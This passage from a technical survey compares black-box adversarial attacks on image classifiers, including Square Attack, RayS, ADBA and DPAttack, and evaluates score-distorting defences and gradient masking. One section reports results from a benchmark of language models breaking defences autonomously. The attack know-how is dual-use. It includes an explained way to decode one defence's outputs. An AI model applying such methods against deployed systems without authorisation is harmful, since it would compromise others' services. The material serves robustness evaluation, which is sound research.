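Square Attack's own updates don't meet the conditions either. The proof needs random updates that overlap, on average, with every direction of change. A 2-by-2 square of one colour never overlaps with a checkerboard direction, which alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels, because the square always contains two raised and two lowered pixels that cancel out. The condition holds for a variant that picks a separate sign for each pixel, but this variant is slower in practice.

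### Which parts of the design matter

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design by replacing one part at a time. They attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255, and at most 10,000 queries.

| Shape of the change | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
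| Random pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

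The full method needs less than a fifth as many queries as random updates. Most of the gain comes from combining squares with one sign per channel. Using one sign per channel lowers the average query count only from 401 to 339 with scattered pixels, but from 153 to 73 with squares. This fits the explanation above, because neighbouring pixels are likely to have similar gradients.

The starting pattern makes less difference to the average but more than halves the median, so it mainly helps with easy images. The differences are too large to be chance. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the full method averaged 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2. The choice of p matters fairly little on this network, since the average stayed below 140 queries for every value from 0.0125 to 0.4.

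However, every version in the table eventually fooled the network on every image, so the experiment only measures how quickly each one succeeds. It can't show which version would fool a defended network on the most images, because many attacks on such a network fail.

### Undefended ImageNet models

In their main experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on three ordinarily trained networks under the same limits. Square Attack's rivals included Bandits, which estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps, and SignHunter, which searches for the sign of the gradient in ever smaller groups of pixels.

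| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16-BN | Bandits | 2.0% | 394 | 36 |
| | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |
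| | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 query on VGG-16-BN means the striped start alone was enough for at least half of the successful attacks. The query counts leave out failed attacks, but this doesn't favour Square Attack here, because it also had the lowest failure rate on each network.

A budget of 0.05 is more than three times RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. At the smaller budget, Square Attack still failed on only 0.3% of images for ResNet-50, 0.5% for VGG-16-BN and 5.4% for Inception v3. But it needed an average of 652, 424 and 1,013 queries respectively, about five to fourteen times as many as at 0.05, even though the models had no defence.

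Forcing a particular wrong label also takes many more queries. On Inception v3 at the larger budget, the targeted version succeeded on every image but needed 4,584 queries on average, compared with 197 when any wrong label counted as success.

The L2 version is also less efficient. Under an L2 budget, changing one part of the image leaves less room for changes elsewhere. The attack therefore picks two square windows, removes the change from one, and uses the freed budget to strengthen the change in the other. With an L2 budget of 5, it failed on 0.7% to 7.1% of images and needed 377 to 1,100 queries on average.

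Square Attack remains hard to beat on these undefended networks. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) tests a newer method in which a group of candidate pictures moves towards a weighted average of the best ones. With random squares like those in Square Attack, the method needed about 227, 96 and 40 queries on average for the three networks, slightly more than the 2020 results in each case.

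### Adversarially trained MNIST models

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The usual L∞ budget is 0.3, which lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image, with up to 20,000 queries per run, and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded.

| Adversarially trained model | Best earlier white-box result | Square Attack |
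|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.13% | 88.25% |
| TRADES | 93.33% | 92.58% |

The figures are robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On Mądry and colleagues' model, Square Attack came within 0.12 points of the best white-box attack, or 12 of the 10,000 test images. On the TRADES model, it broke 75 more images than the best white-box attack. An attack that doesn't use gradients can therefore find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, even on genuinely robust models.

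Square Attack's result on Mądry and colleagues' model has held up well. It is still the best black-box result in a comparison by Roith and colleagues, where the best white-box result is 88.0% accuracy under attack. Their own method reduced accuracy to 88.53%. Ordinary PGD reduced it only to 89.62%, a worse result than Square Attack's or theirs.

However, 50 runs of 20,000 queries add up to a million queries for each image that survives, which would cost about $2,400 at the 2018 price mentioned earlier. The experiment is therefore useful for someone who owns the model and wants to measure its robustness, but it gives little evidence of what an attacker who has to pay for queries could do.

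MNIST is also an unusually favourable case for black-box attacks. Croce and Hein found that Square Attack outperformed the other attacks in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST models they tested. On CIFAR-10 it is normally weaker than the gradient-based attacks, though it can expose defences that mask their gradients.

### Why adversarial training slows the search

Part of the explanation is that fewer images can be broken at all. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack breaks 37.5% of the test images that the TRADES network labels correctly. If the other 62.5% have no adversarial examples, a search limited to 10,000 queries per image will use all 10,000 on each of them. The average over all correctly labelled images would then be at least 6,250 queries, even if the attack broke the rest immediately.

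But the search is also slower on adversarially trained networks, even for images that other attacks can break. The best comparison uses two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, both attacked at 4/255. On the undefended one, nearly all attacks succeeded, and half of the successful ones needed no more than 213 queries. Yatsura and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained one with a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a listed robust accuracy of 27.6%, so about 36% of images were classified correctly but known to be breakable. Square Attack had broken about a tenth of that number after 500 queries and about two fifths after 5,000. The two experiments used different schedules for the square size, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

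A second likely cause is that each query changes the scores less. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this kind of smoothness with the local Lipschitz constant. If no class score can change by more than K times the size of the change to the picture, an attack with budget ε can lower the margin by at most 2Kε, because the correct score can fall by Kε while a rival rises by Kε. With K = 10 and a budget of 8/255, the limit is about 0.63, so no attack within that budget can break a picture with a larger margin.

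Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and TRADES were among the methods that produced the smoothest networks. Croce and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks of the same design and found that the ordinarily trained one was the least smooth at every layer. These results measure the networks' smoothness, not Square Attack's progress on them. The attack uses only the sign of each change, so smaller changes slow it down only if the margin doesn't shrink in the same proportion. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident, so the attacker has a smaller margin to overcome. We can therefore only infer that the change per query is small compared with the margin, but the inference is reasonable because these networks are trained to prevent exactly such changes.

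The striped start probably works less well too. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added wave patterns of different frequencies to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. High-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the picture. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more robust to high frequencies but slightly less robust to the lowest. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a study with a similar result.

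Stripes one pixel wide contain many high frequencies, so adversarial training should make a network less sensitive to them. But Yin and colleagues didn't test random stripes, and their patterns were more than twice as large in L2 norm as the attack's initial stripes at 8/255. Even if the stripes became useless, that would probably explain only a small part of the slowdown, because replacing them with random values on the undefended ResNet-50 raised the average only from 73 to 91 queries.

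The schedule for the squares also matters. Yatsura and colleagues trained two very small networks to choose the squares' size and colours based on how often recent changes had succeeded. They trained the networks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, then used them to attack other models without access to gradients. After 500 queries, attacks using the networks lowered accuracy on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models by an average of 4.29 percentage points more than the better of the two fixed schedules. After 5,000 queries, the difference was only 0.38 points.

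Poor settings therefore explain some of the slow start, but they also slow the attack on undefended models. On the undefended ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.05, the learned settings reduced accuracy after 500 queries from 8.8% to 2.9%. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, accuracy with the learned settings was still 45.8% after 5,000 queries, so the attack had broken only about half the number of images known to be breakable.

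## Defences that mislead one kind of attack

An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker with only the scores can do. So if Square Attack, which uses only the scores, succeeds on more pictures than the gradient-based attacks, those attacks have missed adversarial examples. The usual cause is gradient masking.

### When the gradient is a poor guide

Xiao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 network with an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer computes 5.0, 4.0, 3.9 and 1.0. It passes on 5.0, 4.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 4.1, the output jumps to 5.0, 0, 4.1 and 0. The gradient doesn't account for this jump because it only describes how the output changes while the same values are kept. In a deep network with thousands of values per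 layer, the set of kept values can change so often that the gradient is no longer accurate after a very small change to the image.

Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for their defence, but Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% with AutoAttack. Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points after the three gradient-based attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

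Xiao and colleagues' network has non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, so RobustBench's admission rules don't exclude it. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning to AutoAttack. It appears when Square Attack, run after the white-box attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A score with this warning may need checking with an adaptive attack. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues' network was the only one on the leaderboard that triggered it.

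Two older defences show how much work it can take to get past gradient masking with PGD. Clean Logit Pairing trains a network to give similar scores to randomly paired clean pictures, and Logit Squeezing penalises large scores. Other researchers had already broken both, but on MNIST they needed up to 10,000 random restarts of PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the same models with a single run of Square Attack and at most 20,000 queries per picture. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10:

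| Model | PGD, one run | PGD, many runs | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Logit Pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Clean Logit Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

A single PGD run would have made both MNIST models look fairly robust. Some black-box attacks, such as Bandits and SignHunter, can also fail when the gradient is misleading, because they estimate the gradient or its signs. On the MNIST models, SignHunter did little better than one run of PGD.

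Gradient masking can also affect a network that is genuinely robust to another kind of change. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model resists L∞ changes of up to 0.3, but Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under an L2 budget. A budget of 2.0 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white.

| L2 budget | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 runs | SignHunter | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
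| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

SignHunter fails here because its L2 version changes all 784 pixels by the same amount. At a budget of 2.0, that amount is only 2/√784, or about 0.07. The model was trained to resist changes more than four times as large, so SignHunter tries only changes that the model is robust to. PGD can change pixels by different amounts, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute its failure to gradient masking instead.

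### Random scores

Other defences leave the network alone and distort the scores it returns. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the raw scores by a random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 1,000. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label never changes, but the ratio between any two class probabilities does:

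p′_i / p′_j = (p_i / p_j)^m

Suppose there are two classes, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The true margin is 0.20, but if m is 0.5 the attacker sees about 0.10. The next candidate is better for the attacker, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and a true margin of 0.10. If m is now 5, the attacker sees about 0.46 and discards the candidate. Square Attack compares each reply with the lowest margin so far, so one query with a small m can make it reject many later improvements.

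Dashtbani and colleagues tested this defence on ordinarily trained networks, with a budget of 12.75/255 and up to 10,000 queries per picture. With the range from 0.5 to 1,000, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43.05% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and to 48.52% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, without changing clean accuracy.

An attacker can send the same picture several times and average the replies. Against the ResNet-18, this attack succeeded on 42.53% of pictures with ten replies per step, and on between 70% and 76% with 25, 50 or 100. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cancel out the randomness by sending many more queries.

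An attacker should be able to get round this defence with fewer queries than averaging needs. The defence only multiplies all the scores by the same number, m, which doesn't change AutoAttack's DLR loss. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the attacker receives the scaled raw scores, so a version of Square Attack that used the DLR loss would get the same value from a single query whatever m was. Their adaptive test covers only averaging, so it probably makes the defence look stronger than it is.

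### Scores that reverse direction

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence, uses no randomness. Its simplest version makes the margin appear to rise when it is falling, so an attacker can beat it by looking for higher margins. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) demonstrated this on RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network. With this version of AAA, the network's accuracy was 79.9% under ordinary Square Attack but 17.5% when the attack reversed direction each time it stalled.

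Dashed Line Defense is designed to make both directions unreliable. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ. If b is the bottom of an interval and r is the true margin's distance above b, the attacker sees one of two values:

upper value: b + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower value: b + hτ − hr

Each interval is cut into narrow strips that use the upper and lower formulas in turn. Fu and colleagues set τ to 6 and h to 0.3, so in the first interval above zero the attacker sees either 1.8 + 0.7r or 1.8 − 0.3r:

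| True margin | Formula | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | upper | 3.90 |
| 2.8 | lower | 0.96 |
| 1.4 | lower | 1.38 |
| 1.0 | upper | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | lower | 1.74 |

An attacker who lowers the true margin from 3.0 to 2.8 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. After that, every better picture in the interval looks worse. Square Attack can escape only if a single step takes the true margin below zero, which changes the label.

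Fu and colleagues tested three ordinarily trained ImageNet networks on 1,000 correctly classified pictures, with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They tried four versions of Square Attack. The most effective against their defence used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a candidate that looks worse. The table gives accuracy under attack:

| Network | Undefended, ordinary attack | Undefended, annealing | Defended, ordinary attack | Defended, annealing |
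|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 61.5% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 78.0% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Annealing is a poor attack even when there is no defence. It leaves the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, while ordinary Square Attack leaves it with 1.6%. The defended network's 60.9% accuracy is therefore mostly due to the weak attack.

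An attacker who knows τ and h could also mount a much stronger attack by inverting the formulas. In each interval, the lower formula never gives a value above b + hτ and the upper formula never gives one below it, so the attacker can tell which formula produced a reply and work out the true margin. For example, a reply of 0.96 is below 1.8, so it came from the lower formula, and r = (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8. Ordinary Square Attack could then use the recovered margins as if there were no defence. None of the four versions that Fu and colleagues tested does this, although their code and settings are public.

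Fu and colleagues also prove that an ordinary attack is very unlikely to succeed against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. If the defence uses the upper formula with probability p and each step changes the true margin by less than s, the chance of success is at most p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and s = 0.5, that is 0.5^11, or about 1 in 2,000. But the proof assumes that the clean picture has a margin of at least τ and that the attacker always follows the reported margin, so it doesn't cover an attacker who decodes the replies.

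Javeri and colleagues propose a third defence, Gradient Confusion, which uses the network's own gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a wrong direction. With 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%, while Random Logit Scaling reduced it to 47.31%. They also tried adapting the attack on an ImageNet transformer. Averaging succeeded on 24.04% of pictures and reversing direction on 30.12%, but ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 33.83%, so neither was a good adaptive attack on this defence. Averaging wouldn't be expected to help, because the defence always gives the same reply to the same picture.

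### Why a white-box check is needed

All three defences return the same label as the original network for every picture, so the defended model has the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy as the original. An evaluator can therefore measure its robust accuracy by removing the defence and running AutoAttack on the original network.

Neither Dashtbani and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report such a test. Both groups used only ordinarily trained networks, as Javeri and colleagues did in their main experiments. The ordinarily trained networks on RobustBench have 0% robust accuracy at smaller budgets than these papers used, so the defended models probably have robust accuracy close to zero too.

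These two papers do not test Random Logit Scaling or Dashed Line Defense in combination with adversarial training. If the TRADES network returned distorted scores, AutoAttack could still break the same pictures on the underlying network, so its robust accuracy would still be at most 53.08%, though Square Attack's success rate might fall sharply. A low success rate for a score-based attack can therefore come from adversarial training, distorted scores, or both.

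Running AutoAttack on the whole defended model might not reveal the problem. Dashed Line Defense has no randomness or optimisation loop, and its formulas have non-zero slopes, so it seems to satisfy RobustBench's admission rules. But where the lower formula applies, the gradient of the reported margin points the wrong way, which could mislead the white-box attacks as well as Square Attack. The 0.2-point warning appears only when Square Attack finds adversarial examples that the other attacks missed, so it won't appear if they all fail on the same pictures.

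These defences can still make attacks harder for someone who has no access to the weights and relies on the scores. But a service that returned only labels would give such an attacker even less information. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both say their defences don't stop hard-label attacks. Distorted scores are also less useful to honest users. Random Logit Scaling with the widest range of m raised the ResNet-18's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) from 2.7% to 4.5%.

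### Breaking a defence and lowering its score

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences without human help. The model gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial examples within a fixed L∞ bound. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as simple exercises for a course. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

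Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 to run in the required form and computed gradients for 22, but a single-step attack using them worked on only 13. In some failures, such as k-winners-take-all, the gradient was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. On the course exercises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of 24 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. These results are from March 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

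Carlini and colleagues deliberately included only one or a few variants of adversarial training in the benchmark. The many published variants train the network differently, but an attack on one is likely to work on the others. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model can find and bypass the particular trick that makes a defence look robust.

The same threshold is much harder to meet against a sound defence, such as the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. That network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, so an attack would have to lower its robust accuracy from 73.71% to below 46.84%. This would mean breaking almost 2,700 more test pictures than are known to be breakable, while improvements on AutoAttack have usually found ten or fewer additional breakable pictures on leading models.

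The threshold is less informative for weaker networks. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is only about half a percentage point above its threshold, so the model would count as broken if an attack fooled it on about 50 more pictures. Yet its robust accuracy has fallen by less than two points since Mądry and colleagues first reported it, compared with 45 points for Xiao and colleagues' network.

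## RayS and later attacks that see only the predicted label

The score-distorting defences in the previous section all leave the label unchanged, so they don't hinder a hard-label attack, which uses only the label. But most queries return the same label. If a small change lowers the correct class's lead from 3.0 to 2.8, Square Attack can detect the improvement from the scores, but an attacker who receives only labels can't tell which picture is better.

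Attackers get round this by ignoring the budget at first. A large enough change usually alters the label, and the attacker can then measure how far it will shrink. Let f be the predicted label and d a direction, which says how each colour value moves relative to the others. The distance to the decision boundary along d is

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·d) ≠ y

The attacker finds the distance g(d) by binary search, which tries the midpoint of the remaining range and keeps the half where the label changes. Ten queries narrow a range of 1 to about 0.001, a quarter of one colour step. The attacker can use this distance in place of the missing score, but finding it takes about ten queries, while Square Attack gets a margin from each query. The search assumes that the label changes only once along the line. If it changes back further out, the search may miss the nearest crossing.

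### HopSkipJump

At the boundary itself, a tiny change can tip the label either way, so every reply is informative. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use this to estimate the gradient. Their attack starts from a misclassified picture, moves to a boundary point x_t by binary search, and adds B small random changes of length δ:

estimate = (1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b

Each u_b is a random direction, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, so the average tends to point towards a wrong label. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary with another binary search, and repeats. The L∞ version uses only the signs of the estimate.

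Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate points along the true gradient as δ shrinks, provided the gradient varies smoothly near the boundary. A single estimate can still be poor, as measured by its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. If the boundary is flat, 100 replies typically give a cosine of about 0.14 on a CIFAR-10 picture and about 0.02 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

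### How RayS searches

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate gradients. It considers only directions d whose entries are each +1 or −1, for the same reason that Square Attack uses only the two ends of each value's range. Every colour value then moves by the same amount r, and the attack succeeds once g(d) is no larger than ε.

1. Set every sign to +1 and find the distance by binary search.
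2. Split the list of signs into two equal blocks.
3. Flip all the signs in one block and query the picture at the best distance so far.
4. If the label is still correct, undo the flip. This costs one query.
5. If the label is wrong, keep the flip and search for the new, shorter distance.
6. After trying every block, split each one in half and repeat until the distance is within the budget or the queries run out.

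For example, take a greyscale picture of eight pixels and a budget of 0.08. The correct class has a margin of 1.2, and each pixel's change lowers the margin by the size of the change times a weight. The weights, which the attacker doesn't know, are 3, 2, 4, 1, −3, −2, 2 and −1. With every sign at +1, the weights add up to 6, so the label changes at a distance of 1.2/6 = 0.2. Ignoring the limits on valid colours, the search goes like this:

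| Blocks | Signs tested | Label at the best distance so far | New distance | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + + + + + + + + | | 0.200 | 10 |
| Two | − − − − + + + + | correct | | 1 |
| Two | + + + + − − − − | wrong | 0.086 | 9 |
| Four | − − + + − − − − | correct | | 1 |
| Four | + + − − − − − − | correct | | 1 |
| Four | + + + + + + − − | correct | | 1 |
| Four | + + + + − − + + | wrong | 0.075 | 8 |

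The attack succeeds after 31 queries. If the perturbation limit were smaller, it would go on to flip the signs of single pixels, and the last flip would reduce the distance to 0.067. Every sign would then match the sign of its weight, and no other direction would reach the decision boundary in a shorter distance.

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, a version of RayS that flips the sign of one value at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. On a real network, flipping several signs at once may still give a better direction. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels also has too many values to try individually. It has 150,528, and with 10,000 queries RayS can't get below blocks of about 18 values.

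RayS works very well on ordinary networks. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 99.8% of pictures, compared with 19.9% for HopSkipJump.

### RayS on defended models, and its leaderboard

Chen and Gu also attacked five defended CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures, with a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255) and up to 40,000 queries. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks:

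| Defence | HopSkipJump | RayS | Square Attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 54.0% | 52.7% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| TRADES | 71.6% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 66.6% | 42.5% | 58.2% | 60.1% | 57.9% |
| Feature Scattering | 70.0% | 44.5% | 55.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 70.5% | 46.9% | 69.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% |

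On the first two models, RayS is slightly weaker than the attacks that use scores or gradients. On the other three it is far stronger, although it receives less information. Chen and Gu's explanation is that PGD and Square Attack try to increase a loss, which can be a poor guide to how close a picture is to being misclassified, while RayS tries to reduce the distance to the decision boundary, which it measures directly. RayS is therefore useful for detecting defences that only look robust.

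RayS is less suitable for measuring a model's robustness. AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' model with 44.04% accuracy and the Adversarial Interpolation model with 36.45%, so the RayS figures are about ten points too high for both. The gap is about four points for TRADES. Testing on only 1,000 images would normally account for a point or two of these gaps.

Chen and Gu also set up a public leaderboard of models' accuracy under RayS. Croce and colleagues found that the leaderboard tended to overstate robustness, even compared with the figures in the defences' original papers. For example, Mądry and colleagues had already lowered their model's accuracy to 45.8% with their own attack, while RayS lowered it only to 54.0%.

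### Why matching the gradient's signs may not be enough

In the eight-pixel example, the best direction consists of the signs of the weights, which are also the signs of the gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that RayS approaches the signs of the gradient on real networks too. Moving every value by the full budget in that direction is the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack that came before PGD.

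That would be a good result for an attacker who sees only labels, but PGD is stronger. The gradient at the original picture describes the network well only near that picture. PGD recalculates the gradient after each small step, so unlike a single-step attack, it can reverse the direction in which it changes a value, as it did for green in the earlier example.

The argument by Liu and colleagues doesn't put a ceiling on RayS. RayS tests real distances, so it could find a better direction than the gradient's signs at the original picture. Their guarantee is

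sgn(∇L) · d ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G_max)(1 − ϖ)

The left side is the number of matching signs minus the number of mismatches. ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, G_max is an upper limit on any one of those values, and ϖ is the total error from choosing imperfect blocks. If the average absolute value is a tenth of G_max, the formula guarantees only that at least 55% of the signs match, even when ϖ is zero.

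The proof assumes that the loss is close to linear over each change, that the decision boundary is locally flat, and that RayS chooses a nearly ideal block at every stage. The last assumption already contains much of what the theorem is meant to explain. A separate theorem covers randomly drawn directions. By its formula, it takes about 15 trillion draws to have a 50% chance of finding a direction with a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. As stated, this theorem can't hold for every gradient, because if only one colour value affected the loss, no direction of +1s and −1s could have a cosine above 0.018.

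Getting the last signs right matters more on a robust model. Suppose the network is linear near the picture and all its weights have the same size. If a share a of the signs is right, the boundary is 1/(2a − 1) times as far away as in the best direction. On an ordinary network whose nearest boundary is 1/255 away, a budget of 8/255 is enough once about 56% of the signs are right. If adversarial training has moved the boundary to 6/255, the attacker needs 87.5%. Random guessing gets about 50% right, which is already close to what the ordinary network requires. Reaching 87.5% may take a long search through small blocks, where each successful flip shortens the distance only slightly.

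### ADBA compares two directions at once

RayS uses most of its queries to measure distances precisely, even early on, when every direction is still far outside the budget. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by finding only which of two directions changes the label at a shorter distance. It flips one block of the current direction to make the first candidate and the next block to make the second, then queries both at the same distance. If only one changes the label, ADBA keeps that one. If both do, it tries a shorter distance, and if neither does there, it tries a longer one. If neither candidate changes the label at the best distance so far, ADBA keeps its old direction.

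On the eight-pixel picture, ADBA starts at a distance of 1 without searching. Flipping the second half changes the label and flipping the first half doesn't, so ADBA chooses the second half after two queries. RayS needed 20 queries to reach the same direction, although by then it had also found that the distance was 0.086. ADBA has established only that the distance is at most 1, so it can replace a good direction with a worse one. The next two candidates both have a distance of 0.3. Both change the label at a distance of 1, so ADBA would adopt one of them, even though its current direction is much better. Wang and colleagues accept this risk because checking against the old direction doubled the number of queries and brought little improvement.

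They also work out the best trial distance. If a share a of the possible distances lies below it, the chance that exactly one candidate succeeds is 2a(1 − a), which is highest, at one half, when the trial distance is the median. A comparison then takes two trials on average, or four queries, while a binary search takes about ten. This assumes the two distances are independent, which is doubtful because both candidates come from the same direction. In practice, the version that uses an estimated median averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round.

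On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, this version of ADBA averaged 686 queries and succeeded on 99.3% of images, while RayS averaged 1,244 queries and succeeded on 98.8%. All six networks in the comparison were trained in the standard way, so these results don't show whether ADBA helps against adversarially trained ones.

### DPAttack starts from the picture's own frequencies

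RayS and ADBA both start by brightening the whole picture, which usually changes the label only if the brightening is large. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured average starting distances of 0.518 for RayS, 0.354 for ADBA, and 0.078 for the main starting direction of their own method, DPAttack.

DPAttack gets this direction from the picture without any queries. It separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into small blocks, often 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. It measures how much each pattern's strength varies between blocks. It then draws random strengths with the same spread, adds the resulting waves to the picture, and keeps only the sign of the change at each colour value. DPAttack compares this direction with a second one made from random coloured squares and starts from the better of the two.

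The method relies on networks being most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs. For ViT-B-32, a transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across brightness and the two colour channels. For an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, it was 0.70 for brightness but −0.17 and −0.41 for colour. Liu and colleagues consider the negative correlations a minor problem because networks are much less sensitive to the colour channels.

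The starting direction contains many runs, or stretches of equal signs, and fixed blocks often cut through them. Suppose the signs begin + + + −, and flipping the three plus signs would help the attacker by 3 while flipping the minus sign would hurt by 2. RayS, flipping all four signs as one block, would gain only 1. DPAttack treats each run as a unit, combines runs into groups, and compares two groups at a time, much as ADBA compares blocks. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, this leaves about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 units when the wave blocks are 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, respectively.

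Liu and colleagues prove that the wave-based start matches the gradient's signs more often than chance. They assume that the wave strengths are normally distributed, the picture's frequencies correlate positively with the gradient's on average, and a random stand-in for the gradient is accurate enough. The negative colour correlations make the result less certain for the robust network.

They also prove that, after any number of queries, searching by runs should match at least as many signs as searching by fixed blocks. The proof assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks and that the start already matches more than half of the signs within those blocks. Under the same assumptions, another theorem predicts that searching by runs needs fewer queries when few runs overlap each block of the gradient. But in the paper's measurements, the largest 2% of gradient values change sign at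 almost every pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in transformers. Blocks that small barely fit the assumption of coherence, so the experiments are better evidence for DPAttack than the theorems are.

### Tests on adversarially trained models

Liu and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks, using 200 images for each test and at most 1,000 queries per image. The CIFAR-10 model is a RobustBench WideResNet that they don't identify further. The ImageNet model is a WideResNet-50 trained at ε = 8/255, which they attacked at a larger ε of 0.05 (12.75/255). They don't state ε beside the CIFAR-10 result, but they used 0.05 in their tests on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. BounceAttack and TtBA, like HopSkipJump, estimate the boundary's orientation from many labels.

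| Attack | CIFAR-10 success rate | Average queries | ImageNet success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
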